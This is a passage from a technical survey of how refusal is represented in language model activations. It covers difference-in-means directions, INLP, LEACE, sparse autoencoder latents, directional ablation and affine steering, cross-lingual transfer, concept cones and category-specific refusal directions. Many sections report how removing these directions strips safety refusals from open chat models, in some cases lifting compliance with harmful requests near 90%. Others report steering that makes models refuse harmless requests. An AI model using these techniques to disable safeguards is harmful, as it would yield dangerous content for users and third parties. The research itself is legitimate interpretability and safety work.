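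If each harmful prompt has a harmless partner, one can compute a difference dᵢ = xᵢ⁺ − xᵢ⁻ for every pair, stack these differences as the rows of a matrix, and take its singular value decomposition. The first direction v₁ maximises

Σᵢ (v·dᵢ)²

over all unit vectors v, and the next few directions extend it to a subspace. Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, describe an influential early use, in which Bolukbasi and colleagues built a "gender subspace" of word vectors from pairs such as "he" and "she".

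Large differences increase the sum above, whatever causes them. If the pairs in the two-dimensional example are random, their differences have mean (2, 0) but also contain the correlated noise of both prompts, and v₁ is (0.94, 0.33). Standard principal component analysis (PCA) subtracts the mean first, which here removes the mean difference the researcher wants and leaves (0.71, 0.71), the direction of the correlated noise. Closely matched pairs avoid much of this noise, because whatever the two prompts have in common cancels. The sign of v₁ is arbitrary, so the researcher must check which end corresponds to refusal.

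| Method | What it maximises | Direction in the example | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference in means | Gap between the class averages | (1, 0) | 84% |
| Linear discriminant analysis | Gap relative to the spread within classes | (0.78, −0.62) | 95% |
| Differences of random pairs, mean kept | Total squared size of the differences | (0.94, 0.33) | 78% |
| Differences of random pairs, mean subtracted | Variance of the differences | (0.71, 0.71) | 70% |

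The accuracies assume normal distributions, classes of equal size and a threshold halfway between the averages.

PCA on the activations themselves can also pick out the wrong feature. When Marks and Tegmark took activations at the last word of each statement instead of at the punctuation after it, the top principal components sometimes separated the statements by that word. Statements ending in "China" formed a cluster whether they were true or false.

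### Removing everything a probe can read

A concept may be readable along many directions. Iterative nullspace projection (INLP), the method of Ravfogel and colleagues, collects them one at a time:

1. Train a linear classifier to predict the concept, and call its direction ŵ₁.
2. Remove the component along ŵ₁ from every activation.
3. Train a new classifier on what remains, remove its direction too, and continue until no classifier does better than guessing.

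The directions are orthogonal and together span a subspace. Ravfogel and colleagues applied 35 rounds of removal to word vectors. Beforehand, a linear classifier separated male-associated from female-associated words perfectly. Afterwards its accuracy was 49.3%, but a small nonlinear network still reached 85%. They concluded that dozens to hundreds of orthogonal directions span the gender subspace.

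That count can overstate how many directions the concept occupies, because INLP can remove more than necessary. In the two-dimensional example, the first round of INLP removes (0.78, −0.62). The class averages still differ along the remaining line, where a second classifier gets 68% right, so INLP removes that line too, leaving neither dimension. Removing (1, 0) alone would have made the averages equal and kept the second coordinate. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) reports that, in real word vectors, removing just the difference-in-means direction hid gender from linear classifiers about as well as 35 rounds of INLP and disturbed the words' nearest neighbours less.

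*LEACE* (2023) explains why one projection can be enough, with a proof that no linear classifier can improve on a constant guess if and only if every class has the same average activation. (The theorem measures classifiers by their expected loss, for any loss function that is convex.) The paper then derives the way of equalising the averages that changes the activations least, in mean squared distance. For two classes, the formula reduces to

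x′ = x − [w·(x − μ) / (w·δ)] δ

where μ is the overall average, w is Σₓ⁻¹δ and Σₓ is the covariance of all the activations together. This w points the same way as the one from linear discriminant analysis. The method, also called LEACE, therefore reads the concept with the probe and subtracts along the difference in means.

In the example, LEACE moves the activation (2, 1) to (1.8, 1). Resetting the first coordinate to its overall average would move it to (1, 1). LEACE makes a smaller change because the second coordinate predicts a fairly high first coordinate, and the predicted part contains no information about refusal. Over all activations, the mean squared change is 1.36 with LEACE and 2 with the reset.

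*Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) notes that LEACE removes at most one direction, measured in whitened coordinates, for any two-class concept. One-direction erasure works whatever the shape of the two classes, so its success is not evidence that refusal is one-dimensional. After erasure, a nonlinear classifier may still detect the concept, and the paper points out that a linear score can still help rank examples from the two classes. Ravfogel and colleagues add that erasing a concept across a whole dataset can leave it detectable within a part of that dataset. Gender may still be detectable among nurses after it is no longer detectable across all professions, and refusal could similarly remain detectable within one topic.

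Rocchetti and Ferrara (2026), in *Refusal Beyond a Single Direction*, compared difference in means with INLP on refusal in five open chat models. They tested the INLP directions with nullspace projection, which removes an activation's components along them, and with counterfactual flipping, which moves the activation to the other side of the classifier boundary. Flipping suppressed refusal about as well as directional ablation with the difference in means, but nullspace projection was consistently weaker. Flipped activations landed in the opposite cluster, whereas projected ones landed between the harmful and harmless clusters. They suggest that a model may represent the absence of a concept differently from its opposite. The first few INLP directions accounted for most of the suppression. The later ones had much less effect on behaviour, although the concept could still be read from them.

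*Extracting Persona Subspaces Through Iterative Nullspace Projection For Modulation* (2026) reports 22 INLP directions for refusal. The number of these directions that affected whether the model refused varied with the category of harm. But as the two-dimensional example shows, finding 22 directions does not necessarily mean that refusal has 22 dimensions.

### Directions from a sparse autoencoder

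The methods so far all start from labels for the concept. A sparse autoencoder needs no such labels, because it learns its latents, the directions from which it rebuilds activations, from a large body of general text. Kazei used one that the Qwen team had trained, with 32,768 latents. Its encoder computes a non-negative strength a_f(h) for each latent and keeps only 50 of them above zero. The decoder then forms the sum

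h ≈ Σ_f a_f(h) d_f

where d_f is the fixed direction of latent f. Training minimises the error of this approximation, so the directions depend on what helps to rebuild activations in general. Labels come in afterwards, when the researcher looks for latents that match the concept. Kazei did this in three ways:

- Put the probe's refusal direction through the encoder and see which latents become active.
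- Compare the refusal direction with each decoder direction d_f.
- Compare each latent's average strength on refusals with its average strength on wrong answers.

Only latent 2191 ranked in the top eight on all three. It was active on every refusal, but also on 49% of the wrong answers. Its direction favours variants of the word "as", and the model's refusals nearly always began "As of my knowledge cutoff". The cosine between this latent's direction and the probe's was only 0.16 to 0.25, depending on which prompts Kazei used to train the probe, but still above the roughly 0.02 expected by chance.

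*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction* (2026) combines the two approaches. It computes a separate difference in means for each category of refusal, breaks each difference down into latents, and compares the latents across categories.

The set of latents also limits what one can find. Kazei's autoencoder explained only half of the variance in the activations, and it was trained on data from the base model instead of the chat model under study. A concept may be split across several latents, or a latent may include parts of other concepts. Kazei found no latent for wrong answers comparable to latent 2191, but notes that the activations may still contain such a signal.

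### Choosing a layer and a token

A difference in means can be computed at every layer and token, so a method also needs a rule for choosing among them. *COSMIC* (Siu, Crispino and colleagues, 2025) takes its candidates from the last five template tokens after the request, which encode less of the request's specific content than its own words do. With L layers, this gives 5L candidates, or 160 for a model with 32 layers.

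Arditi and colleagues chose among the candidate directions by intervening with each one and checking whether the model's first token was typical of a refusal, such as "I" or "As". Siu and colleagues object that a compliant reply such as "I can do that!" also begins with "I", while a refusal such as "Here's why I cannot help" begins with neither token. The researcher must also know in advance how a given model phrases its refusals.

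COSMIC replaces this check with a comparison of activations. It first finds the 10% of layers where harmful and harmless prompts have the lowest cosine similarity. For each candidate, it then adds the direction while the model runs on harmless prompts, and ablates it while the model runs on harmful ones. Let ā and b̄ be the average activations on harmless and harmful prompts without any intervention, joined across the chosen layers, and let ā₊ and b̄₋ be the averages after addition and ablation. COSMIC selects the candidate with the highest score

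cos(ā₊, b̄) + cos(ā, b̄₋)

COSMIC gives a direction a high score if adding it makes the model's activations on harmless prompts resemble those on harmful prompts, and ablating it makes activations on harmful prompts resemble those on harmless ones. It excludes late layers and any direction that greatly changes the model's predictions on harmless prompts. Siu and colleagues report that COSMIC's directions steer about as well as those from earlier methods. They also report that the method works on a model that has been made to refuse everything, whose text no longer shows which requests it would normally refuse. Like the selection method of Arditi and colleagues, COSMIC needs interventions as well as recorded activations. A direction can also score highly because it reflects topic instead of refusal, since two sets of prompts that differ in topic will have different activations at the layers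 that represent topic.

A direction estimated from a late layer may represent the next word instead of the decision behind it. Kazei's probe used final-layer activations, and when Kazei converted its direction into scores for the vocabulary, the ten highest-scoring tokens were all versions of "as". Taking activations from a position a few tokens away can change the result just as much, as Zhao and colleagues' clusters at the end of the request and the end of the prompt show.

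### What else differs between the prompts

Many refusal directions are estimated from harmful requests in AdvBench and harmless ones in Alpaca, a collection of ordinary instructions. The two sets differ in topic, wording and length as well as in harmfulness. Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa (2026), in *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models*, instead had a language model rewrite each AdvBench request as a template and fill it with a harmless action and object. One of their examples pairs a tutorial on picking a front-door lock with one on drafting a weekly meal plan. They also made pairs for ambiguous questions and for questions about fictional entities.

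In Qwen3-4B, directions from these matched pairs consistently changed the refusal rate more than directions from separate datasets did. This suggests that the usual prompt sets dilute the direction with irrelevant differences. But the test may explain part of the advantage, because Itai and colleagues tested both kinds of direction on matched pairs. Matching also leaves some confounds, since locks and meal plans are different topics. Marks and Tegmark dealt with a confound by adding data that reverses it. A true statement such as "The city of Paris is in France" contains two closely associated words, but adding "not" makes it false while keeping those words. A set of refusal prompts could likewise include harmless requests with alarming words and harmful requests with mild ones.

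Another safeguard is to check how well the prompts' text alone predicts the label. Kazei trained classifiers on words, length, topic and similar features, and compared each probe with the best of them. A probe was 98.2% accurate at detecting questions about events after the model's training cutoff, but text features alone reached about 95%, largely because the questions named the year. The probe for whether the answer would be correct gained at most about 3 percentage points over the text, which was within the noise. The probe for distinguishing refusals from wrong answers gained 7.4 points, about four times the variation between test splits. This is better evidence that the activation contains information about refusal beyond the obvious features of the question. *Measuring Alignment-Induced Activation Shifts Correctly* (2026) shows that the chat template is a further confound when researchers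 compare two checkpoints instead of two sets of prompts.

Estimates from small samples have more random error. Itai and colleagues used 64 pairs, and cite earlier work with 20 and 128. If V is the variance within each class, summed over all coordinates, and there are n independent prompts per class, the squared error in δ averages 2V/n. For example, if there are 4,096 coordinates with variance 1 each and the true difference has length 8, then with 128 prompts per class the error also has length of about 8, and the estimated direction has a cosine of about 0.71 with the true one. With 20 prompts per class, the cosine falls to about 0.37. Both estimates would improve if the true difference were larger or if matched pairs cancelled part of the variance.

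Repeating the estimate on different halves of the prompts shows how stable it is, but doesn't reveal a confound present in both halves. To test whether a direction lies in a subspace, *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) compares it with random directions that have the same covariance as the activations. These tend to lie along the dimensions in which activations vary most, so they overlap with estimated subspaces more than uniformly random directions do.

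### Readable information that the model may not use

A model can't use information that is missing from its activations, so if even a sufficiently powerful classifier can't detect a concept at some point in the network, the model doesn't use it there. But a successful probe doesn't show that the model uses the concept. Later layers may not use the direction the probe found, or the probe may rely on something correlated with refusal, such as the topic of the request.

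Kazei compared two probes, one trained on activations before the model's final normalisation step and the other on activations after it. They separated refusals from wrong answers equally well, but when Kazei added their directions to the model's activations, the first had only half as much effect on whether the reply opened like a refusal. The direction of latent 2191 in an autoencoder was mostly different from the probe directions, and needed about half the dose of the more effective one to have the same effect. Another latent in the autoencoder was associated with apologies and was active on 97% of refusals. Adding its direction never made the model open with an apology, even at doses at which latent 2191 had its full effect.

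## Intervention tests of a single refusal direction

Researchers test whether a model uses a direction by changing its activations while it runs and checking whether its replies change. If the model stops refusing when researchers remove the direction, then the direction is necessary for refusal. It is sufficient to trigger refusal if adding it makes the model refuse harmless requests. A direction can meet one of these conditions without meeting the other.

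A negative result is harder to interpret. If two directions carry the same information, removing only one may change nothing, even though the model uses both.

### Random directions as a control

A large enough disturbance can stop a model from refusing simply by damaging it. Researchers therefore repeat the experiment with a random direction. If that works equally well, the effect does not depend on the direction they estimated. Itai and colleagues ran this control only once. They drew each coordinate of a vector from a normal distribution and scaled the vector to length one. In Qwen3-4B, its cosine with their estimated direction was within about 0.02 of zero. Strengthening the intervention changed the refusal rate along the estimated direction but had no clear effect along the random one.

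The effect of steering also depends on the size of the added vector. Kazei added vectors in three random directions and in the direction of a probe trained on shuffled labels. None changed the model's refusals while the added vector was shorter than the activation itself. At a larger size, one random vector eliminated some refusals. Results from steering with very large vectors are therefore weak evidence about any particular direction.

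Removing random directions as a control has given mixed results. *Fast Multi-dimensional Refusal Subspaces via RFM-AGOP* reports that this raised the share of harmful requests that Qwen3 1.7B answered from 22% to 45%, but that removing as many as ten random directions had no effect on the 8B and 14B versions. The control is also weaker than it seems, because removing a direction subtracts only the activation's component along it, and in 4,096 dimensions the component along a random direction is typically only 1/64 of the activation's length. If the component along the refusal direction is much larger, removing it changes the activation more. A fairer control would remove an unrelated direction with an equally large component, such as the difference in means between two topics.

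### The experiment on 13 chat models

Arditi and colleagues ran both tests on each of 13 chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. For each model, they took 128 harmful and 128 harmless requests and computed the difference between the two sets' mean activations at every layer and every template token after the request. Each difference was a candidate direction.

They chose one candidate direction per model using 32 other harmful requests and 32 other harmless ones. They measured the log-odds that the reply would begin with a token typical of that model's refusals, and picked the candidate whose removal lowered these log-odds most on harmful requests, subject to three conditions. Adding the candidate had to raise the average log-odds on harmless requests above zero, which corresponds to a probability above 50%. Removing it had to leave the model's predictions on harmless requests almost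 unchanged. The candidate also could not come from the last fifth of the layers, where directions may represent only the next word.

The chosen directions came from depths ranging from about a quarter of the way through Llama 2 70B to more than three-quarters of the way through Qwen 72B. They also met the first condition by different margins. Adding the direction gave refusal tokens average log-odds of 7.7 in Llama 3 8B, which makes a refusal token almost certain, but only 0.13 in Llama 3 70B, a probability of about 53%.

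For the main removal test, Arditi and colleagues used 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench, a public collection covering ten categories of harm. They removed the activations' component along the refusal direction at every layer and every token while the model wrote its reply. They then checked whether each reply contained a typical refusal phrase and whether Llama Guard 2, a model trained to detect harmful content, classed it as safe. The unmodified models refused nearly all the requests. With the component removed, all 13 models refused less often and wrote unsafe replies. In Llama 3 8B, the share of replies with a refusal phrase fell from 95% to 1%, and the share classed as safe fell from 97% to 15%.

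The addition test used 100 harmless instructions from Alpaca. The difference-in-means vector was added at its full length at every token, but only at the layer it came from. The models then refused harmless instructions, sometimes with invented reasons. Gemma 7B, for example, declined to list the benefits of yoga, saying that the poses could strain the body. Changing one layer is enough for addition but not always for removal, because later layers can add the component back.

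Removing the direction lowered scores on five general benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning and arithmetic by less than one percentage point on average, and most changes were within the noise. The clearest exception was Qwen 7B, which lost 2.0 points on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, and 6.3 on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. These results make general damage to the models an unlikely explanation for the loss of refusal.

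Scores on TruthfulQA, however, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions, fell in all 13 models, by 1.0 to 5.9 points. Many of its questions concern conspiracies, stereotypes and misinformation, which are close to topics that models refuse to discuss. When asked why the government lies about UFOs being alien ships, the unmodified Llama 3 8B replied that the government does not lie about this. With the direction removed, it suggested reasons for a cover-up. Removing the direction therefore seems to reduce some disagreement with the user as well as outright refusal.

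### How much the result proves

Arditi and colleagues chose each model's direction from a set of candidate differences in means, based on its effect on refusal. This does not inflate the main results, because the test requests did not overlap with those used for selection. However, the experiment shows only that at least one candidate in each model controls refusal, not that any difference in means would. Arditi and colleagues call the work an "existence proof". A random control that matched this selection process would generate as many random directions as there were candidates, choose the best by the same rules, and test that one.

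The count of refusals is also imperfect. It treats any reply containing one of twelve phrases, such as "I'm sorry" or "I cannot", as a refusal. Llama 3 70B with the direction removed explained that the Earth is round when asked for proof that it is flat, which counted as not refusing. Gemma 7B answered a request about bombs with what amounts to a bath bomb recipe. The opposite error occurred when Qwen 72B wrote that it could not help, then gave harmful advice anyway.

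In Llama 3 8B, 1% of replies contained a refusal phrase but 15% were classed as safe, so at least 14% were classed as safe without containing such a phrase. The fall in the safety score shows that most of the drop in refusals was real. Arditi and colleagues also checked that the modified model could still write the usual refusal sentences, so removing the direction had not simply blocked those words. However, *Fast Multi-dimensional Refusal Subspaces* notes that rewording the instructions to a model-based judge can change its scores.

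The tests also do not establish what the direction represents. Arditi and colleagues point out that it could represent harm or danger, which then leads the model to refuse. The separate harmfulness direction that Zhao and colleagues found, described earlier, makes this plausible.

The experiment is also weaker evidence about dimension than the phrase "a single direction" suggests. In the earlier example, a model represents weapons requests along (1, 0) and privacy requests along (0, 1), so the difference in means points along (1, 1). If harmless requests lie at (0, 0) and the model refuses whenever either coordinate exceeds 0.6, this one direction passes both tests. Removing it turns (1, 0) into (0.5, −0.5) and (0, 1) into (−0.5, 0.5), so the model answers both requests. Adding (1, 1) to a harmless request makes the model refuse it. But the model still has two separate grounds for refusing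 and needs both coordinates to represent them.

Real models show a similar pattern. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* estimates directions for 11 kinds of refusal in Gemma 2 9B, including refusals of harmful requests and of requests too incomplete to answer. The cosines between these directions were typically 0.4 to 0.6, and some pairs were almost orthogonal. Adding any of the 11 still increased refusals of harmful and harmless requests in nearly the same way, and the refusals differed mainly in style. Removing the safety direction almost eliminated safety refusals, but the model still refused roughly 30% to 50% of requests that were incomplete, unanswerable or beyond its abilities. One direction can therefore change refusal even though refusal as a whole is not one-dimensional.

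### Why zero is not a neutral value

Directional ablation sets an activation's component along the refusal direction to zero. Marshall, Scherlis and Belrose (2024), in *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function*, object that zero has no special meaning, because activations are often far from the origin and even a harmless prompt may have a large component along the direction.

Suppose that the component averages 10 on harmless prompts and 14 on harmful ones. Setting it to zero moves a harmful prompt well past the harmless average, to a value the model may never have encountered. Setting it to 10 makes the prompt look harmless in this respect. In the notation of the previous section, where μ₋ is the average activation on harmless prompts and δ is the difference in means, the intervention that Marshall and colleagues propose is

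x′ = x − (r̂·x)r̂ + (r̂·μ₋)r̂ + αδ

The second term removes the current component, the third adds the harmless average in its place, and the last adds a chosen amount of refusal. Every prompt in the example gets a component of 10 when α = 0 and 14 when α = 1. Adding δ alone would move harmless prompts from 10 to 14 and harmful ones from 14 to 18, so the result would still depend on the prompt.

This account is called affine because the level of refusal is a linear function of the activation plus a constant:

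level of refusal = r̂·(x − μ₋) / ‖δ‖

The level of refusal is 0 at the harmless average and 1 at the harmful average. The constant makes this measure independent of the origin. If one shifted every activation by the same vector and adjusted the later layers to compensate, the model would behave exactly as before. The level of refusal would also stay the same, because the harmless average would shift with the activations. However, setting the component along the refusal direction to zero would have a different effect than before the shift.

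Marshall and colleagues tested the affine method on ten models. In Llama 3 8B, it made refusal depend less on the prompt than simple addition did, though α values around −0.5 and 1.5 worked better than 0 and 1. In a version of RWKV v5, a recurrent network without attention, directional ablation produced nonsense, while the affine method produced coherent text. The reference value may not be the only reason for such differences because, as Siu and colleagues point out, the affine method changes a single layer, whereas Arditi and colleagues' method changes all of them.

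Ablation to zero probably worked in the original 13 models because the component of their activations along the refusal direction was already fairly close to zero on harmless prompts. Arditi and colleagues' comparison of ablation with subtraction in Llama 3 8B supports this. Subtracting the difference-in-means vector stopped refusals as effectively as ablation did, but it also pushed harmless activations away from their usual values. Subtraction raised the model's prediction loss on its own ordinary replies from 0.195 to 0.441, while ablation raised it to 0.213.

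### The same direction in other languages

If the direction represents refusal and not some feature of English prompts, removing it should also reduce refusal in other languages. In *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) translated the usual English prompts into 13 languages. Removing the direction estimated from English made models from the Yi, Qwen2.5, Llama 3 and Gemma 2 families comply much more often in every language. Removing directions estimated from German, Chinese or Thai also increased compliance. Compliance with harmful requests approached or exceeded 90% in all the languages in which the models normally refuse. Adding a direction reduced compliance, usually to near zero.

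The directions were also nearly parallel across languages. Part of this similarity could come from the data, because translated prompts share topics as well as harmfulness. The interventions are better evidence because they change what the model does.

Wang and colleagues also asked why models refuse less in some languages if the refusal direction is the same. They suggest that harmful and harmless prompts are less clearly separated outside English. They measured separation with the silhouette score, which runs from −1 to 1 and is higher when points are closer to their own group than to the other. In Llama 3.1 8B, the score was 0.50 for English, 0.32 for Yoruba and 0.22 for German. Poor separation can't be the whole explanation, because the model complied with 83% of harmful requests in Yoruba and only 3.5% in German, even though German had the lower score.

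In *Minionese*, Ifebi, Kong and Mehrotra (2026) studied 18 languages. Llama 3.1 8B answered about 8% of translated harmful requests in five high-resource languages, but over 70% in the nine languages with the least training data. In languages such as Turkish and Hindi, probes could still distinguish harmful from harmless prompts well, but the activations had too small a component along the English refusal direction to trigger a refusal. In Yoruba and Zulu, the probes were close to chance in late layers. This analysis uses recorded activations, so it does not prove that the small component causes the compliance.

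In *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?*, Ivanova (2026) added the English refusal direction to Qwen2.5 14B's activations and measured how often the model complied with harmful requests in other languages. Compliance fell from 88% to 41% in Bashkir, from 92% to 43% in Tajik, and from about 25% to 1% in Belarusian.

Transfer in the other direction failed. Removing the direction estimated from Bashkir left compliance in English at only 6%, and the Tajik direction raised it to just 33%. At first sight they seemed to work on their own languages, where compliance after removal was 72% and 92%, but it had been that high or higher beforehand. Ivanova corrects for this by dividing the change in compliance by the largest increase possible:

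Δ = (compliance after − compliance before) / (1 − compliance before)

The Tajik direction had a Δ of 0 in Tajik, and the Bashkir direction had a Δ of −1.30 in Bashkir. A likely reason is that when a model hardly ever refuses in a language, there are few refusals from which to estimate a direction. The English direction, by contrast, still had a substantial effect in both languages after the correction.

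### Newer models and other architectures

Bosco and Srinivasan (2026), in *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention*, looked for a refusal direction in Falcon-Mamba, a state-space model that passes information between tokens through a running state instead of attention. Removing the model's own direction led to unsafe replies to 41.5% of harmful requests. Removing directions mapped from another model gave 44% to 45%, while removing a random direction passed through the same kind of map gave 9.0%. The random direction was orthogonal to the model's refusal direction, so the map could not have added any of the refusal direction to the control.

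The results for recent transformers are less uniform. *Fast Multi-dimensional Refusal Subspaces* gives the share of harmful requests that Qwen models answered with harmful information before and after the removal of one difference-in-means direction:

| Model | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 1% | 65% |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 20% | 80% |
| Qwen3 4B | 2% | 51% |
| Qwen3 8B | 0% | 7% |
| Qwen3 14B | 0% | 6% |

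Intervening on a single direction changed most replies in the smallest Qwen3 model but very few in the two largest. The random control showed that some of the effect in the smallest model was not specific to refusal. The experiment chose layers by how well a classifier separated the prompts there and did not test every candidate's effect on refusal, so another single direction might still work in the larger models.

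*Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* reports a similar contrast. Removing one direction from OLMo-3 7B reduced refusal from 25% to zero and hardly changed the model's moral judgements, although the low starting rate limited how large the effect on refusal could be. In GPT-OSS-20B, no single direction removed refusal on a varied set of new prompts. That model reasons in writing before it replies, and this reasoning can change whether it refuses, so its decision may not be settled at the end of the prompt, where researchers usually estimate the direction. Written reasoning can't be the only obstacle, since the small Qwen3 models also reason before replying. Size alone doesn't explain the failures either, because removal worked in older models with 70 billion parameters or more.

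## Evidence that refusal has more than one dimension

One direction can control refusal even in a model that refuses for several reasons, as the example of weapons and privacy requests showed. Finding one such direction therefore does not rule out others. Researchers have searched for more directions that pass the same tests, and have estimated separate directions for different kinds of refusal.

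### Concept cones

Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, looked for refusal directions by optimisation instead of averaging activations. Their search starts from a random direction and adjusts it step by step until it meets three requirements:

- The more of the direction one adds to the activations, the more likely the model is to refuse.
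- Removing the direction selectively stops refusals of harmful requests.
- Removing it leaves the model's replies to harmless requests unchanged.

Because of the last requirement, removing the optimised direction lowers TruthfulQA scores less than removing the difference in means does. In Gemma 2 9B, the score fell from 61.1 to 52.8 when the difference in means was removed, but only to 56.7 with the optimised direction. Across seven models, the drop was about 40% smaller on average with the optimised directions. Some of the original drop therefore came from how researchers had estimated the direction.

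Wollschläger and colleagues then searched for several directions at once. If b₁, …, b_N are mutually orthogonal directions, the concept cone they generate is

R_N = {λ₁b₁ + … + λ_N b_N, with every λᵢ ≥ 0 and at least one above zero}

In two dimensions, the cone is a quarter of a plane. The whole plane would also contain −b₁, which would make refusal less likely when added. Every direction in the cone, including those between the edges, has to meet the three requirements, so the search optimised randomly drawn directions from inside the cone as well as the edges. The researchers also tested 256 random directions from each finished cone.

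They found cones of up to five dimensions in models from the Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families. Five is not a sharp limit, because the share of sampled directions with only a weak effect grew gradually as the number of dimensions increased, although in Gemma 2 2B the cones became much worse beyond four dimensions. Larger Qwen2.5 models had better high-dimensional cones than smaller ones. One possible reason is that the 14B model has more room for orthogonal directions that affect refusal, since its activations have 5,120 dimensions and the 1.5B model's have only 1,536.

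A concept cone shows that many directions can change refusal, but the model may still combine them into one number. Suppose that harmful requests lie at (1, 1), harmless ones lie at (0, 0), and the model refuses whenever the two coordinates add up to more than 1.2. Removing (1, 0) moves a harmful request to (0, 1), where the sum is 1, so the model answers. Removing (0, 1) or any direction between the two also makes the model answer. For example, removing (0.6, 0.8) leaves (0.16, −0.12), with a sum of 0.04. Adding 1.3 times any of these unit vectors to a harmless request brings the sum above 1.2, so the model refuses. The quarter-plane between (1, 0) and (0, 1) is therefore a concept cone, even though the decision depends only on the component along (1, 1).

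Wang and Miehling (2026), in *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models*, asked the narrower question of how many dimensions are needed to control refusal reliably. They define a behaviour's steering dimensionality as the dimension of the smallest subspace that can do this. For refusals that come from safety training, it was one, although several distinct directions gave comparable control, as in the example. They also studied refusals in general contexts, and conclude that the geometry depends heavily on context and can be much more complex than a single direction.

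### Orthogonal directions that affect each other

The edges of a cone are orthogonal, which might suggest that they work independently. Within one layer, they do. If r·v = 0, removing the component along v leaves the component along r as it was:

r·(x − (v·x)v) = r·x

But the next layer is nonlinear and computes its output from the whole altered activation, so removing v early on can change how much of r the later layers add to the residual stream.

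Wollschläger and colleagues searched for a refusal direction orthogonal to the difference in means. They ran models on 128 harmful requests while removing one of the two directions, and recorded the cosine between the other direction and the activation at the last token of the prompt. In Gemma 2 2B, removing either direction lowered the cosine for the other in later layers.

They therefore propose a stricter condition, representational independence. Two directions λ and μ are representationally independent if, at every layer ℓ under study,

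cos(x⁽ˡ⁾, λ) = cos(x⁽ˡ⁾ with μ removed, λ)

cos(x⁽ˡ⁾, μ) = cos(x⁽ˡ⁾ with λ removed, μ)

"Removed" here means removed at every layer, so the condition covers effects that build up as the activation passes through the network. Real directions meet the condition only approximately. The researchers added the squared differences between the condition's two sides to the loss their search minimises, and looked for directions independent of the difference in means and of every direction already found.

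The search found several directions that affected refusal more than a random direction did, but each new one had a weaker effect than those before it. Either the growing list of constraints made the search harder, or the models have only a few such directions. A random direction is also a weak baseline, because the search optimised the directions it found to affect refusal.

Removing several independent directions together from Gemma 2 2B had a larger effect than removing one, but combining difference-in-means directions from different layers brought no improvement. The independent directions are therefore unlikely to be copies of one signal in different layers, though they could still contribute to the same decision. In the example above, the model could compute the two coordinates separately and then add them, and removing both would reduce the sum more than removing one.

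### Different kinds of refusal

In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) collected prompts for 11 kinds of refusal and non-compliance, based on the reasons for refusing. Six concern safety or content policy, including hate speech, help with crimes and unqualified professional advice. Two concern the model's limits, covering requests for something it can't do and "humanizing" requests that treat it as a person. Two more cover incomplete and unanswerable requests, and the last is over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests.

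The refusal directions in Gemma 2 9B typically have cosines of 0.4 to 0.6 with each other, but the values vary widely between pairs of categories. The directions for hate speech and crime have a cosine of 0.92, and those for unanswerable and unsupported requests 0.80. The general safety direction and the one for incomplete requests have a cosine of only 0.13. Sampling error can't explain the low values, because directions estimated from different samples of the same category had average cosines above 0.95.

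The method can produce a cosine of 0.5 even when two kinds of refused request have nothing in common that harmless requests lack, so that value alone is not evidence of a large common component. The method computes every direction except the one for over-refusal by subtracting an average over prompts from the same harmless pool. Suppose that the averages for two kinds of refused request and the harmless average are all equally far apart. The three averages then form an equilateral triangle, and the two directions from the harmless corner meet at 60 degrees, which gives a cosine of 0.5.

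Adding the directions is a better test of what they share. Joad and colleagues used 200 requests, half of which a model should refuse, chosen so that the unmodified model responded correctly to half of each group. At the highest strength, Gemma refused at least 92% of each group, whichever direction was added. When a model refuses nearly everything, differences between the directions' effects are hard to detect, so this result is weak evidence about what they share.

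Lower strengths are more informative. Adding the hate-speech direction at a strength of 30 made Gemma refuse 98% of the requests it should refuse and 65% of the harmless ones. The humanizing direction needed a strength of 60 to produce similar rates, 100% and 66%. The directions differ in how strongly they act, but the trade-off between refusal and over-refusal is almost the same. The direction for incomplete requests was a partial exception. Even at the highest strengths tested, it made Llama 3 8B refuse only 65% of the requests it should refuse and 70% of the harmless ones. The rates for Qwen 7B were 50% and 47%.

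The choice of direction changed the reasons the models gave for refusing. With the humanizing direction, Gemma cited its own limits in every refusal. For example, when asked for help with stealing money, it replied that it was an AI and not capable of theft. With the direction for incomplete requests, 76% of its replies said the request was unclear, and with the crime direction, 88% cited safety or ethics. The pattern was weaker in Llama, where the most common reason under the humanizing direction was safety, at 48%. These figures come from 25 prompts per direction.

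Removing directions reveals larger differences. Before removal, Gemma refused all 47 test requests in each category. Without the safety direction, it refused none of the requests about hate speech, crime or inappropriate topics, but it still refused 34% of the incomplete requests and about 45% of the unanswerable, unsupported and humanizing ones. Non-safety refusals therefore depend on something besides the safety direction, though they seem to depend on it too, since more than half of them disappeared when it was removed. Llama and Qwen refused between 11% and 49% of the same non-safety requests after removal. Those figures are harder to interpret because the researchers chose requests that Gemma refused, and Llama and Qwen may not have refused all of them before removal.

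In another of their experiments, the effect of removing a direction depended on the prompts used to estimate it. On a common set of requests, removing any one of the 11 category directions changed at most about 14% of Gemma's refusals, although adding any of them could make it refuse almost everything. Each direction is therefore sufficient but not necessary for refusal. Removing a direction estimated from a mixture of all 11 categories had a much larger effect, though the size of the effect varied with the sample of prompts.

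### Shared and category-specific latents

Joad and colleagues used sparse autoencoders to see what the directions have in common. For each of the 11 categories, they ranked 16,384 latents by how much more often each was active on refused requests than on harmless requests the model had answered, and listed the top 1,000. At each of three layers in Gemma, between 878 and 893 latents appeared on all 11 lists. They interpret these, about 5% of all the latents, as a small core that all kinds of refusal share. They also describe a longer tail of latents that appear on only one or a few lists and match a particular topic or style.

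The overlap may exaggerate the size of the core. A sparse autoencoder activates few latents on any one token, so a list of 1,000 may include many that hardly distinguish refused from answered requests. If their scores are nearly tied, the same latents could fill out every list. In a more convincing test, the researchers averaged the directions of only the top ten latents for each category and added the result to the activations. Refusal and over-refusal again rose together, whereas random sets of latents had weaker and less regular effects.

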